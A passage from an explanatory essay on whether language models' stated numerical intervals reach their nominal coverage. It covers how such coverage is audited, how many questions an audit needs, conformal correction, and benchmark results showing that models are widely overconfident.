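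Althoubi's own experiment tested whether reasoning makes the problem worse, by measuring the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. Eight open models answered 1,171 questions eight times each. They included two sizes of Qwen3, which can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights. On one set of mathematics questions, the probability for the smaller Qwen3 model rose from 38% to 51% with reasoning, and it rose in all ten comparisons across the two sizes and five sets of questions. It was much lower on AIME, a mathematics competition, where it stayed at or below 26% even with reasoning. Close agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, though wide disagreement can be a useful warning.

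One can also repeat the analysis on the same data. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) has an AI agent read a finished analysis and say how often the answer would come out more positive if the agent redid the work 100 times with slightly different reasonable decisions. This prompt specifies what to repeat, which a bare request for a "90% interval" doesn't. But all 100 analyses would use the same dataset, so if it leaves out everyone without a telephone, every analysis will leave them out too.

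### Drawing new questions

Neyman noted in his 1937 paper that the thousandth decimal of π, though unknown to him, was a constant, so the probability that it was any given digit could only be zero or one. The digit at a randomly chosen decimal place, however, is a random variable, and the thousandth decimal is one of the values it might take. Similarly, a language model's interval for one city either contains the city's population or does not, because the population is a fixed number. But if an auditor draws a city at random from a list, the probability that the model's interval for that city holds equals the model's coverage over the whole list.

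Benchmarks of stated intervals rely on this kind of repetition. Epstein and colleagues write that a 95% interval should have close to 95% coverage "under repeated evaluation". In their study, each repetition is a new order-of-magnitude puzzle.

The resulting claim is weaker than Neyman's. His 90% applied to each problem separately, so it held whatever problems users brought. For a language model that answers from memory, the 90% depends on drawing questions at random from the list, so the audited figure may not apply to a user who asks only about cities that have recently merged with their suburbs.

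The coverage figure also doesn't show how the hits are distributed. A model with 90% coverage might have a 90% chance of success on every city, or it might succeed on the same 90% of cities in every run and always fail on the rest. The studies of repeated errors suggest something closer to the second pattern. Berger's conditional frequentism is an attempt to deal with such differences by adjusting the reported level to the strength of the evidence in each case.

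### What a claim of 90% coverage requires

To test a long-run claim about a language model, an auditor first needs a fixed procedure, including the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings and any tools the model can use. The intervals that GPT-4o-mini wrote had much lower coverage than the intervals that researchers built from its token probabilities, so neither figure is the coverage of GPT-4o-mini in general. If a company changes the prompt or updates the model, the old record no longer describes the procedure in use.

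The auditor also needs a set of questions defined precisely enough to sample at random, such as "the current population of every city on this list". "General knowledge" is too vague, because two auditors could follow it and choose quite different questions. If users ask about some kinds of city more than others, the auditor should sample those kinds more often or report a separate figure for each kind.

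The level has to be set before anyone knows whether the intervals contain the true values. Neyman required this of his confidence levels, which are used to calculate the bounds. Suppose a company collects a thousand intervals labelled 90%, finds that 70% of them contain the true value, and relabels them as 70% intervals. The new label may well be better for future answers, but the company can't test it on the thousand old answers, because it chose the label to fit them. Berger allows the level to vary from one interval to the next, but each level then needs its own record of how often its intervals contain the true value.

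Finally, the answers must become known, and whether they do must not depend on whether the interval was right. If an auditor checks predictions of when delayed bridges will open and stops after a year, the only known answers will be early dates, and intervals that were too early will look better than they are. Missing intervals cause a similar problem, because the coverage figure then applies only to questions where the model gave a usable interval. An auditor should decide beforehand whether a refusal counts as a miss, and report the number of refusals either way.

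### How large a record is needed

Suppose an auditor draws n questions independently and the true coverage is p. The observed coverage then has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 90% coverage and 100 questions, this is three percentage points, and about 95% of audits will find a coverage within two standard errors of p.

| Number of independent questions | Usual range of observed coverage when the true figure is 90% |
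|---|---|
| 50 | 82% to 98% |
| 100 | 84% to 96% |
| 400 | 87% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% |
| 3,500 | 89% to 91% |

It takes few questions to detect a gap as large as the one in Berger's example. On 50 questions, a system with 90% coverage has about a 2% chance of missing ten or more, while a system with 70% coverage has a 96% chance. Smaller gaps require many more questions. An auditor who accepts the usual 5% risk of a false alarm needs a little over 300 questions for an 80% chance of detecting that coverage is 85% rather than 90%.

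The auditor should also report an interval for the coverage figure. Some common methods make this interval too narrow, including the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the auditor's own record. If all 15 intervals in a small audit hold, they will also hold in every resample, so the bootstrap will give 100% coverage with no uncertainty. Yet a system with 90% coverage produces such a record about one time in five. The Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, gives 80% to 100% in this case. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested both methods. The basic bootstrap's intervals contained the true rate 69% of the time with 15 cases and 91% with 100, while the Wilson intervals contained it between 94.6% and 96.0% of the time at every sample size.

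All these figures depend on the questions being independent. Seidenfeld objected that questions with a shared cause provide less information than they appear to. When the questions come in groups of equal size, the equivalent number of independent questions is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between hits in the same group. In an audit with ten questions about each of ten countries and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 100 questions provide as much information as about 27 independent ones. The standard error almost doubles, from 3 points to 5.8. If the intervals for each country always held or failed together, the 100 questions would provide only as much information as ten independent ones.

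Repeated runs of one question are an extreme case of this, since a model that misremembers a fact will usually do so every time. Asking 50 questions 20 times each produces 1,000 intervals, but the resulting estimate of coverage may be little more precise than one from 50 intervals. Althoubi therefore calculates uncertainty by resampling whole problems instead of individual answers.

Very high confidence levels take larger records to check because misses are rare. In 100 questions, a calibrated system's 99% intervals should miss about once. A system that misses three times as often still has a 19% chance of missing no more than once, and so appearing calibrated. To be 95% confident that coverage is at least 90%, an auditor needs to see 29 hits in a row. For 99% coverage the auditor needs 299, and for 99.9% nearly 3,000. If any interval misses, the auditor needs a larger sample.

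### Perfect coverage from useless intervals

A system that gives the entire number line as its interval for nine questions in ten, and an empty range for the tenth, would pass an audit of any size. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a system like this, called the Trivial Predictor, as a baseline. It spaces the infinite and empty ranges as evenly as possible, so that coverage returns to the exact target at the end of each cycle. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes a version that chooses between the two at random, and calls its output meaningless because it reveals nothing about the data.

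The objection succeeds against anyone who judges intervals by coverage alone, but frequentists have always asked for sharpness as well. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) considers only procedures that meet the coverage requirement and ranks them by expected width. The trivial system's expected width is infinite, so it ranks below any procedure that reaches 90% coverage with finite expected width.

Neyman made the same demand, and in 1977 he illustrated it with the example on which the bus times are based. A passenger could also estimate θ from the average of the ten waits, which should be about half of θ. The 90% interval would then run from 1.54 to 2.86 times the average wait. Neyman simulated 100 sets of ten numbers and found that both kinds of interval contained the true value about 90% of the time, but those based on the largest number were much narrower. If buses run every 20 minutes, the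 intervals are on average 4.7 minutes wide when based on the longest wait and about 13 minutes wide when based on the average wait.

Ranking by width can go wrong when the audit is small. A system whose true coverage is 85% will get at least 90 hits on 100 questions about one time in ten, and its intervals will tend to be narrower than those of an equally well-informed system that is calibrated. If an auditor accepts every system that reaches 90% and then picks the one with the narrowest intervals, that system may have passed by luck. The interval score has no pass mark, and the trivial system's score becomes infinite the first time it answers with the whole number line.

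## The view that the guarantee must come from outside the model

If an audit finds that a model's 90% intervals contain the true value only 65% of the time, the user learns not to trust the next interval but has nothing better to use. On the third view, the user should use the audited questions to set the width of the next interval. The model supplies initial bounds, and the user works out how far to move them from past questions with known answers. The user doesn't have to trust the model's sense of its own uncertainty, or even decide whether it has one.

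*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) attributes this distrust to the fact that a model learns from human writing how people talk about being sure, but not how often such people are right. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents conformal prediction as a way to make "any heuristic notion of uncertainty" from any model rigorous. If the initial uncertainty estimate is poor, the corrected intervals are wide but still reach the requested coverage.

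Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and several colleagues developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in a 2005 book. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), a 2002 paper led by Harris Papadopoulos introduced the split version, which sets aside some past cases to calculate the correction and leaves the model unchanged. In its simplest form, the split version puts a fixed margin around a single estimate. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) adapted it to correct a lower and an upper bound, which makes it suitable for stated intervals.

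### Correcting an interval with 19 past questions

Suppose a user wants 90% intervals for survey percentages, such as the share of adults who smoke. The user has already put 19 questions of this kind to a model and looked up the answers. Each past question gets a score that measures how far the true value y lay outside the model's bounds l and u:

score = the larger of (l − y) and (y − u)

The score is the distance from the true value to the nearer bound of the interval, and it is negative if the true value is inside. For an interval of 40 to 60, a true value of 65 gives a score of 5, and a true value of 57 gives −3.

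Say that 12 of the 19 intervals contained the true value, and the other seven missed by 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 11 and 20 percentage points. The user ranks all 19 scores from smallest to largest, which puts the 12 negative scores first. The cut-off is the score in position k, where for n past questions

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number.

Here 0.9 × 20 is 18, so the cut-off is the 18th smallest score, which is 11 points. For every new question, the user extends the model's interval by 11 points at each end, so an answer of "40 to 60" becomes 29 to 71.

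The scores keep their minus signs so that the correction can also narrow intervals. If the 18th smallest score had been −4, the true value would have been at least 4 points inside both bounds on 18 of the 19 questions, and the user would move each bound inward by 4. In Romano and colleagues' tests on 11 datasets, intervals from quantile random forests, a standard statistical method, contained the true value 92.6% of the time and had an average width of 2.23. The corrected version had 90.3% coverage and an average width of 1.41, although some of the narrowing came from tuning the method before the correction.

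### Why the new interval holds nine times in ten

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old questions and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The new question's score is not yet known, but under this assumption it is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when ranked with the 19 old scores.

The corrected interval contains the true value exactly when the new score is no higher than the cut-off. In that case, at most 17 old scores are below the new score, so it is among the 18 smallest of the 20. Otherwise, at least 18 old scores are below it, so it comes 19th or 20th. The chance that the interval contains the true value is therefore 18/20, or 90%.

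For n past questions the chance is k/(n + 1). By the definition of k, this is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Tied scores can only raise the chance. The "+ 1" matters most in small samples. With ten past questions, using the ninth smallest score as the correction would have made 90% of the old intervals hold, but a new score has only a 9/11 chance, or 82%, of being among the nine smallest of 11. The formula gives k = 10, which raises coverage to 91%.

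This argument holds however the model works and however good it is, but it requires the user to treat the old questions and the new one alike. If the user tries five prompts on the 19 questions and keeps the one with the smallest cut-off, the old scores will look better than the new one is likely to be. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* includes an exercise on the same mistake, in which someone picks the better of two models by their errors on the past cases and so loses the guarantee. The user should choose the prompt on one set of questions and calculate the cut-off on another.

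Questions can be exchangeable without being independent. Random draws from a fixed list are exchangeable even if no question can come up twice. If an auditor shuffles a list of questions about city populations, looks up the first 19 answers and then takes the next question, the shuffle makes all 20 questions exchangeable. The assumption fails if the 20th question comes from elsewhere, or if the model saw the first 19 answers in training but not the 20th.

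### What the guarantee averages over

The 90% in this proof is marginal coverage, an average over possible new questions and over possible sets of past questions used to choose the cut-off. A company usually draws one set of past questions and applies the resulting cut-off to thousands of answers. Its coverage on those answers could be higher or lower than 90%, depending on which past questions it drew.

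If the questions are independent and no scores tie, we can calculate how far the deployed system's coverage is likely to be from the 90% target. For each past question, the share of all possible questions with a lower score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The share below the cut-off score is the system's coverage. With 99 past questions, coverage behaves like the 90th smallest of 99 random numbers between 0 and 1. It has a Beta distribution with a mean of 0.9 and a variance of α(1 − α)/(n + 2), which is 0.09/101 for α = 0.1 and n = 99, so its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. The system's coverage has a 6% chance of being below 85%. With only 19 past questions, the standard deviation is 6.5 points and that chance is 20%.

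*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of this coverage distribution, while the lower tail gives the risk that an unlucky set of past cases leads to low coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 past cases for most purposes, which typically puts coverage between 88% and 92%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the same distribution for users with far fewer past cases.

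A company with few past cases can pick a stricter cut-off. With 99 cases and the 90th smallest score as the cut-off, there is a 46% chance that coverage is below 90%. Using the 94th smallest score reduces that chance to 6% but makes the intervals wider. This guarantee is stronger than the standard one because it applies to the system the company actually deploys. It also requires the past cases to be independent, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

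High confidence levels need many past cases. At 99% with 98 cases, k is 0.99 × 99 = 98.01, rounded up to 99, but there are only 98 scores. Keeping the guarantee then requires an infinite correction, which makes the interval the whole number line. A finite interval with a 99% guarantee therefore needs at least 99 past cases, compared with nine for 90% and 999 for 99.9%. With exactly 99 cases, the cut-off is the highest score, so one very bad miss sets the correction for every future interval.

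### The correction applied to language models

Epstein and colleagues tested this correction on FermiEval, their benchmark of order-of-magnitude puzzles. It has 500 training questions and 500 test questions from Science Olympiad, an American school competition, with answers between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰. They prompted each model for a lower and an upper exponent in whole numbers at a given confidence level, and allowed brief reasoning first. A model that put nearly all its probability on one exponent was supposed to give that exponent as both bounds.

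The main comparison used small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and an xAI model that the paper calls both Grok-3-mini and Grok 4 Fast. On average, their 99% intervals contained the true exponent about 65% of the time. Coverage stayed roughly flat as the requested level rose from 90% to 99.8%. As an explanation, Epstein and colleagues suggest that the models reason from only part of the range of answers they consider possible. Three open models were also overconfident.

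After the conformal correction, coverage was close to the requested level for all three commercial models. The interval score, for which lower is better, also improved for every model at every level compared. For GPT-4o-mini, Epstein and colleagues could also compare the corrected intervals with those built from token probabilities.

| Nominal level | Interval as written | From token probabilities | After conformal correction |
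|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.92 | 33.32 | 20.78 |
| 95% | 55.58 | 52.70 | 42.68 |
| 99% | 237.57 | 191.03 | 108.98 |

Across the three commercial models, the correction lowered the score by an average of 25.2% at the 90% level, 27.8% at 95% and 59.4% at 99%. The paper's abstract gives the improvement at 99% as 54%, which matches the result for GPT-4o-mini alone. The improvement at 99% is large partly because the scoring formula penalizes misses ten times as heavily at that level as at 90%, while the models missed about as often at both levels.

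Intervals from token probabilities contained the true exponent 85%, 89% and 90% of the time at the three levels. They did much better than the intervals GPT-4o-mini wrote, but fell well short of 99% at the highest level. They need no past answers, but they come with no guarantee, and Epstein and colleagues warn that they are sensitive to the temperature setting and prompt length.

These models were small when the study came out in October 2025, so the 65% may be weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The result for corrected intervals should carry over better, because the proof doesn't depend on the model. But corrected intervals can have good coverage and still be wide. At the 90% level, the width and penalties for GPT-4o-mini's corrected intervals still added up to 20.78 powers of ten per question.

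### One correction for easy and hard questions

The correction moves every bound by the same amount, 11 points in the survey example, however hard the question is. If the model has accurate information about a disease and reports that it affects 2% to 4% of adults, the corrected interval is −9% to 15%. The user can discard the values below zero, but 0% to 15% is still much less precise than the model's original answer. On a question where the model has little information, 11 points may not be enough. Coverage could therefore be close to 100% on easy questions and well below 90% on hard ones, and no method can guarantee the right coverage for every individual question without further assumptions.

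A correction that narrows intervals can also leave an empty interval on easy questions, where the model's interval may already be narrow. If the cut-off is −4 and the model gives an interval 6 points wide, moving both bounds inward by 4 makes them cross.

The older split method puts a fixed margin around a single estimate, so its intervals are as wide for easy questions as for hard ones. Romano and colleagues compared it with their own method, which starts from intervals that already vary with difficulty, on simulated data in which some values were much harder to predict than others. Both methods had about 91% coverage, but the average width was 2.91 with the split method and 1.99 with theirs. A constant correction therefore does little harm if the model's own intervals are already wider for harder questions.

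Another option is to scale the correction. The user divides each score by the width of the model's interval before ranking, so the cut-off becomes a multiple of the width. With a cut-off of 0.5, an interval of 2 to 4 becomes 1 to 5, and one of 20 to 60 becomes 0 to 80. The guarantee is the same, because the proof works for any score the user fixes in advance. However, this correction can't widen an interval whose bounds are equal, which the FermiEval prompt allows. Romano and colleagues avoided a similar problem in a scaled version of the older method by adding a constant to the divisor, so that even a case with almost no estimated uncertainty gets some margin.

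For quantities that differ greatly in size, the user can apply the correction to logarithms, as Qin and Andriushchenko do with the interval score. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a cut-off of 0.1 means dividing the lower bound by about 1.26 and multiplying the upper bound by the same factor. The Montreal range of 4.52 to 4.96 million becomes 3.59 to 6.24 million, and a range of 250 to 270 deaths becomes roughly 199 to 340. On FermiEval, a cut-off of 2 moves each bound outward by a factor of 100.

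*Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2023) compares scaled corrections with separate cut-offs for different groups of cases. A user might calculate one cut-off for questions about rich countries and another for questions about poor ones. Each group then has its own guarantee but needs its own past cases, at least nine for a finite interval at 90% confidence.

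The same idea can help with a model that misses mostly on one side. The models tested by Hobor and colleagues may do this on health surveys, where their estimates were far too low. The ordinary correction would lower the bottom of such intervals as well as raise the top, but Romano and colleagues also describe a version that ranks the errors of the two bounds separately, so that the true value falls below the interval at most 5% of the time and above it at most 5%. This stronger guarantee widened the average interval in one of their comparisons from 1.40 to 1.58. For a 90% interval, it requires at least 19 past cases, because each bound needs its own 95% guarantee.

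### Ratings given by model judges

Companies and researchers often ask a language model to grade another model's output, for example by rating a summary from 1 to 5. People rating the same summary might disagree with the model judge, so a range can be more informative than a single rating. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied conformal prediction to the ratings of a single judge and used the width of the interval to measure the judge's uncertainty.

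Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, extended this to three judges: GPT-4o mini, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The judges rated summaries and written reasoning that humans had already rated. Liu built an interval for each judge from the probability it gave to every possible rating, then averaged the bounds, giving more weight to judges that had been more reliable. Averaging intervals loses the guarantee, so the averaged interval needs its own correction. Liu used 40% of the data to correct the individual judges, 10% to correct the average and 50% for testing, and repeated the experiment with 30 random splits.

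With Romano and colleagues' method, the combined intervals contained the human rating between 91% and 97% of the time, against a target of 90%. Their average width was 1.09 points for the factual consistency of summaries and 3.81 points for answers to DROP, a set of reading questions that involve arithmetic. The rating scale runs from 1 to 5, a range of only 4 points, so the DROP intervals ruled out almost nothing. Combining the judges brought little improvement, since coverage and width were mostly close to the averages for the three judges used alone.

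Several other methods fell short of the target. One, CHR, produced narrower intervals, but their coverage was only 71% to 79% on the four sets of reasoning answers. Under the theorem, harder tasks should widen the intervals and leave coverage at 90%, although Liu remarks that the target is harder to reach on difficult reasoning tasks. The gap is also too large to be chance, because the figures are averages over 30 random splits. Some step must have broken the conditions of the proof, perhaps because the same cases were used both to build and to correct the intervals. A claim that intervals are conformal therefore still needs checking on new cases.

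Coverage rose when Liu adjusted the bounds to whole ratings, so that an interval of 2.2 to 3.9, for example, became 2 to 4. In one case coverage went from 86% to 96% with no change in the average width. The adjustment uses the fact that ratings are whole numbers, which the original intervals didn't reflect.

### Whether the corrected interval is still the model's answer

One objection is that the user asked how sure the model was, and the corrected interval doesn't measure that. When "40 to 60" becomes "29 to 71", the extra 22 points come from the model's errors on other questions. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* makes a version of this objection. It accepts that conformal prediction can supply calibration, but argues that a model built to work directly with quantitative records could itself be calibrated.

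The objection is strongest on the belief view. Epstein and colleagues write in an appendix that their intervals are really credible intervals, based on the model's subjective belief. After correction, the intervals may not fit any single belief. Suppose the model gives 40 to 60 at the 90% level and 45 to 58 at 95%, and the cut-offs widen these by 11 and 12 on each side. The corrected intervals are 29 to 71 and 33 to 70, so the 95% interval lies inside the 90% one. Each level can still have its promised coverage over many questions, but no coherent forecaster could hold both as central intervals for the same quantity.

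Epstein and colleagues reply in effect that the model's own intervals still matter, because well-calibrated ones need smaller corrections and lead to sharper results. Angelopoulos and Bates likewise say that the guarantee holds whatever the starting point, but that how useful the result is depends mainly on the score, which contains the model's information about each case. A user can therefore judge a model's contribution by how narrow its intervals are after correction.

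The size of the correction is a less reliable guide. Suppose the true percentages are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A model that always answers "exactly 50" would need its intervals widened by about 45 points on each side, while one that always answers "0 to 100" would need them narrowed by only about 5. Both end up with 5 to 95 for every question, so the user learns nothing about the particular question from either model. A small correction shows that the raw intervals had roughly the right coverage, but they could have been very wide.

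A user who needs a figure to act on may not mind that the interval is no longer the model's own report. Someone who regards the new question as exchangeable with the old ones should be at least 90% sure, before looking at any of the scores, that the corrected interval will contain the true answer. This is the user's degree of belief rather than the model's, and it can change once the user reads the question. If the question concerns a country whose smoking rate the user half remembers, the user's probability that the true rate lies between 29 and 71 may be far from 90%, and the correction doesn't account for that.

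## How often language models' intervals contain the true value

In the tests published in 2025 and 2026, language models' intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have. About nine in ten of a model's 90% intervals should contain the true value, but eleven models' 90% intervals for figures in the news did so between 62% and 79% of the time. In another study, the 95% intervals for population statistics contained the true value less than half the time. Faults in the tests might account for much of the shortfall in forecasting, but probably not for the larger shortfalls elsewhere.

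### Forecasts of figures in the news

Qin and Andriushchenko built QuantSightBench by using software to turn news articles into 1,000 questions with numerical answers, such as how many million ounces short the silver supply would be in 2025 (117.6). About a quarter of the questions concern business, finance and technology, and the rest range from politics to sport. The questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, after the training data of all 11 tested models ended. The models answered in three settings: with the question alone, with some background text, and with a tool for searching about 320,000 news articles.

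With the search tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage, at 79.1%. Grok 4 reached 76.4% and GPT-5.4 reached 75.3%. The open-weight models GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, at 62.7% and 61.5%. With 1,000 independent questions, these figures would usually vary by only one to three points by chance. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly did better than their predecessors.

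Background text generally raised coverage, and search helped the weaker open models most. However, two stronger models had lower coverage with search than with background text: GPT-5.1 had 74.6%, compared with 76% to 78%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 68.0%, compared with 70% to 73%. Perhaps the articles from the search led these models to narrow their intervals without improving their estimates much. In a small experiment by Hobor and colleagues, web search raised the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%.

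When the prompt named no confidence level, coverage fell for Claude Opus 4.6 as well as GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6's coverage fell from 73.6% to 67.0%, and its average interval score on logarithms worsened from 7.00 to 10.71.

Coverage also fell as the true answers got larger. Most models exceeded 80% on answers between 1 and 10, but above 100,000 most were below 65% and several were below 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble with scale. Part of the drop may come from sorting the questions by their true answers, which can make even a calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. If a forecaster gives 100 to 100,000 as the 90% interval for every question and 5% of the answers are higher, all of those misses fall in the group above 100,000, where coverage is zero. Sorting by the model's median estimate would avoid this problem.

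Confusion about units may also cause some misses. If a model answers "5", meaning 5 million, and the answer key has 5,000,000, the interval will miss even if the figure is otherwise accurate. The scores suggest that errors this large occurred. GPT-5.4 missed on about a quarter of the questions and averaged a score of 7.32. Each miss adds 20 times the logarithm of the ratio between the true value and the nearer bound. If these are natural logarithms, the average miss was by a factor of about four, which is more than one would expect if the intervals were only somewhat too narrow. Just ten answers wrong by a factor of a million would add 2.8 to the average.

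### Population statistics

Hobor and colleagues asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for figures that anyone can calculate from existing datasets but that seldom appear in print. They drew 100 questions from each of four sources: personality tests, an American health survey, international health statistics, and job data from the website Glassdoor. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. Larger models did better, and the rate was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 but 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

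Conformal correction brought coverage close to 95% in most cases, but only by making the intervals much wider. The corrected intervals typically extended 2 to 5 times the original interval's full width on each side of the model's estimate, making them 4 to 10 times as wide as the originals. Hobor and colleagues describe this as an expansion of 2 to 5 times, which counts only one side.

The wording of the questions may have made the intervals narrower. One sample prompt asks for the percentage of people from Germany who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", with a 95% confidence interval, but doesn't specify what score counts as extremely high. A model could also interpret "confidence interval" as a survey's margin of error, which covers only random variation in who was sampled. For a survey of 1,000 people, that margin is at most about three percentage points, even if the model has little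 information about the survey's result.

*OPENESTIMATE*, by Renda, Ross and Andreas, asked more explicitly for uncertainty about the population figure. Its 178 questions use data from Glassdoor, the same American health survey, and PitchBook, a database of company funding. One question is about the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, answered by choosing a type of probability distribution and its parameters, which are enough to calculate an interval at any level.

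The best models' distributions were too wide on job data but too narrow on company funding. A normal distribution has 80% of its probability within 1.3 standard deviations of the mean, but the funding intervals had to extend between two and three standard deviations from the mean to include 80% of the true values. The models also tended to guess too high, whereas those that Hobor and colleagues tested guessed far too low on the health survey. A correction for one set of questions could therefore make estimates on another set worse.

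Most models' estimates were no more accurate than estimates based on five random records from the dataset, such as five patients or five job postings. A calibrated interval should therefore be about as wide as one based on five records. On company funding, the models' distributions were narrower than those based on five records, and their estimates were less accurate.

The models in this study were mostly older and weaker than the ones Hobor and colleagues used, yet some of the distributions they produced were too wide rather than too narrow. Describing a whole distribution may help a model account for its uncertainty. But the two studies also used different questions, so only a test that asks the same models the same questions in both formats could show whether the format explains the difference.

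### Estimates calculated from data

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) covers the most recent models in any of these tests. It tested twelve, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3. Each task gives the model a short story and a table of data. In some tasks, the model must estimate the average effect of one thing on another, such as irrigation on soil erosion, and give a 95% interval. The researchers generated the data from equations they had chosen, so they know the true effect. In many of the tables, they replaced an important variable with several noisy measurements of it.

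Only 39% of 2,231 intervals from language models contained the true effect. Coverage was 56% on an exam modelled on real datasets and 37% on a harder exam. Three-quarters of the intervals that missed were centred in the right place but too narrow. GPT-6 Astra was best at deciding whether the data could answer a question, but it came fourth on the harder exam because its intervals were weaker than its estimates.

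One likely cause of the low coverage is that textbook formulas for confidence intervals account only for random variation in which cases were sampled. They leave out the error from reconstructing a variable from noisy measurements and the uncertainty about which method to use. On one task with a true effect of 0.42, Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in three runs, because the answer depended on how it adjusted for another variable. An interval calculated by formula within any one run wouldn't reflect that disagreement.

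Systems built to predict numbers can do better on average. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested TimesFM-3, a Google model for time series, on nine kinds of simulated series. The model's 80% intervals contained an average of 80% to 83% of the values across the nine kinds at every series length, but coverage ranged from 58% to 92% for individual combinations of kind and length.

### Whether intervals respond to the requested level

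A 95% interval should be wider than a 60% interval for the same question. Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, tested this on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini with almost 7,000 questions about company finances, medicine and general exam subjects. They asked for intervals at five levels of confidence. Coverage for GPT-4o-mini hardly changed:

| Requested level | Company finances | Medicine | General exams |
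|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 16% | 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 18% | 61% | 68% |
| 90% | 19% | 60% | 68% |
| 95% | 21% | 60% | 67% |

On the exam questions, the 95% intervals were much too narrow, but the 60% intervals were somewhat too wide. Judged only by its 60% intervals, the model would have seemed underconfident. The low coverage on questions about company finances may exaggerate the problem, because the original questions rely on a company's financial report and the prompt that Bahaj and colleagues describe doesn't include one. Even without the report, though, a model should have given very wide intervals.

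Bahaj and colleagues also found almost no correlation between an interval's width and the requested confidence level. This is weak evidence by itself, because the answers about company finances run as high as 81 billion, so a few enormous intervals could dominate the calculation. The correlation could still have been close to zero even if the model had made every interval twice as wide at the 95% level as at the 60% level. The flat coverage across levels is more convincing, and it matches what Epstein and colleagues found on FermiEval.

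Larger and newer models widen their intervals when asked for a higher confidence level, but not by enough, as Qin and Andriushchenko's plot for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed. For a normal distribution, a 95% interval is 53% wider than an 80% interval, and a forecaster who allows for rare, large surprises would need an even larger increase.

These findings are compatible, but they don't show that newer models handle confidence levels better. GPT-4o-mini is a small model and the three that responded are large, so either size or age could explain the difference. Testing small models from 2026 at several confidence levels would help separate the two explanations.

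### Whether intervals are wider for harder questions

If a model's intervals are always too narrow but get wider when it is more likely to be wrong, a user can still tell which answers to trust more. Qin and Andriushchenko found some sign of this widening in all 11 models. They divided each interval's width and the error of its midpoint by the true value, and the two ratios rose together.

Dividing both the interval width and the error by the true value could produce some of this pattern. Suppose a model estimates 100, with an interval of 80 to 120, for two questions whose true values are 100 and 20. The relative width is 0.4 for the first question and 2 for the second, and the relative error is 0 for the first and 4 for the second. The model appears to have widened its interval for the harder question, although it gave the same interval both times. Dividing by the model's own estimate instead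 would make the test fairer.

They also found that the intervals contained the true value on about 86% of questions where the model used the search tool once, but on 65% where it used the tool five times. The models probably searched more on harder questions but didn't widen their intervals enough. Renda and colleagues found that wider distributions went with larger errors on the health survey, but not reliably on job data or company funding.

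Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, designed LifeEval, a test whose difficulty they could control exactly. The test fixes the width of the interval and asks for the probability, the reverse of the usual task. The model is given a person's sex and the minimum age they have reached, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the correct probability for each guess from official American life tables, so they could compare it with the model's stated probability without knowing when any individual died.

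Eleven models each answered up to 808 of these questions. For the 1-year range, the hardest, they gave an average probability of 34.2% when the correct figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the easiest, they gave 80.5% when the correct figure was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect, and people show it too.

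Michael and colleagues explain that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. If confidence changes less than accuracy, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even in a system that isn't generally overconfident. A benchmark's calibration results therefore depend partly on how hard its questions are. The wider preregistered study also included trivia, logic puzzles and reading questions. Across all the question sets, the models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles and mostly underconfident on science trivia.

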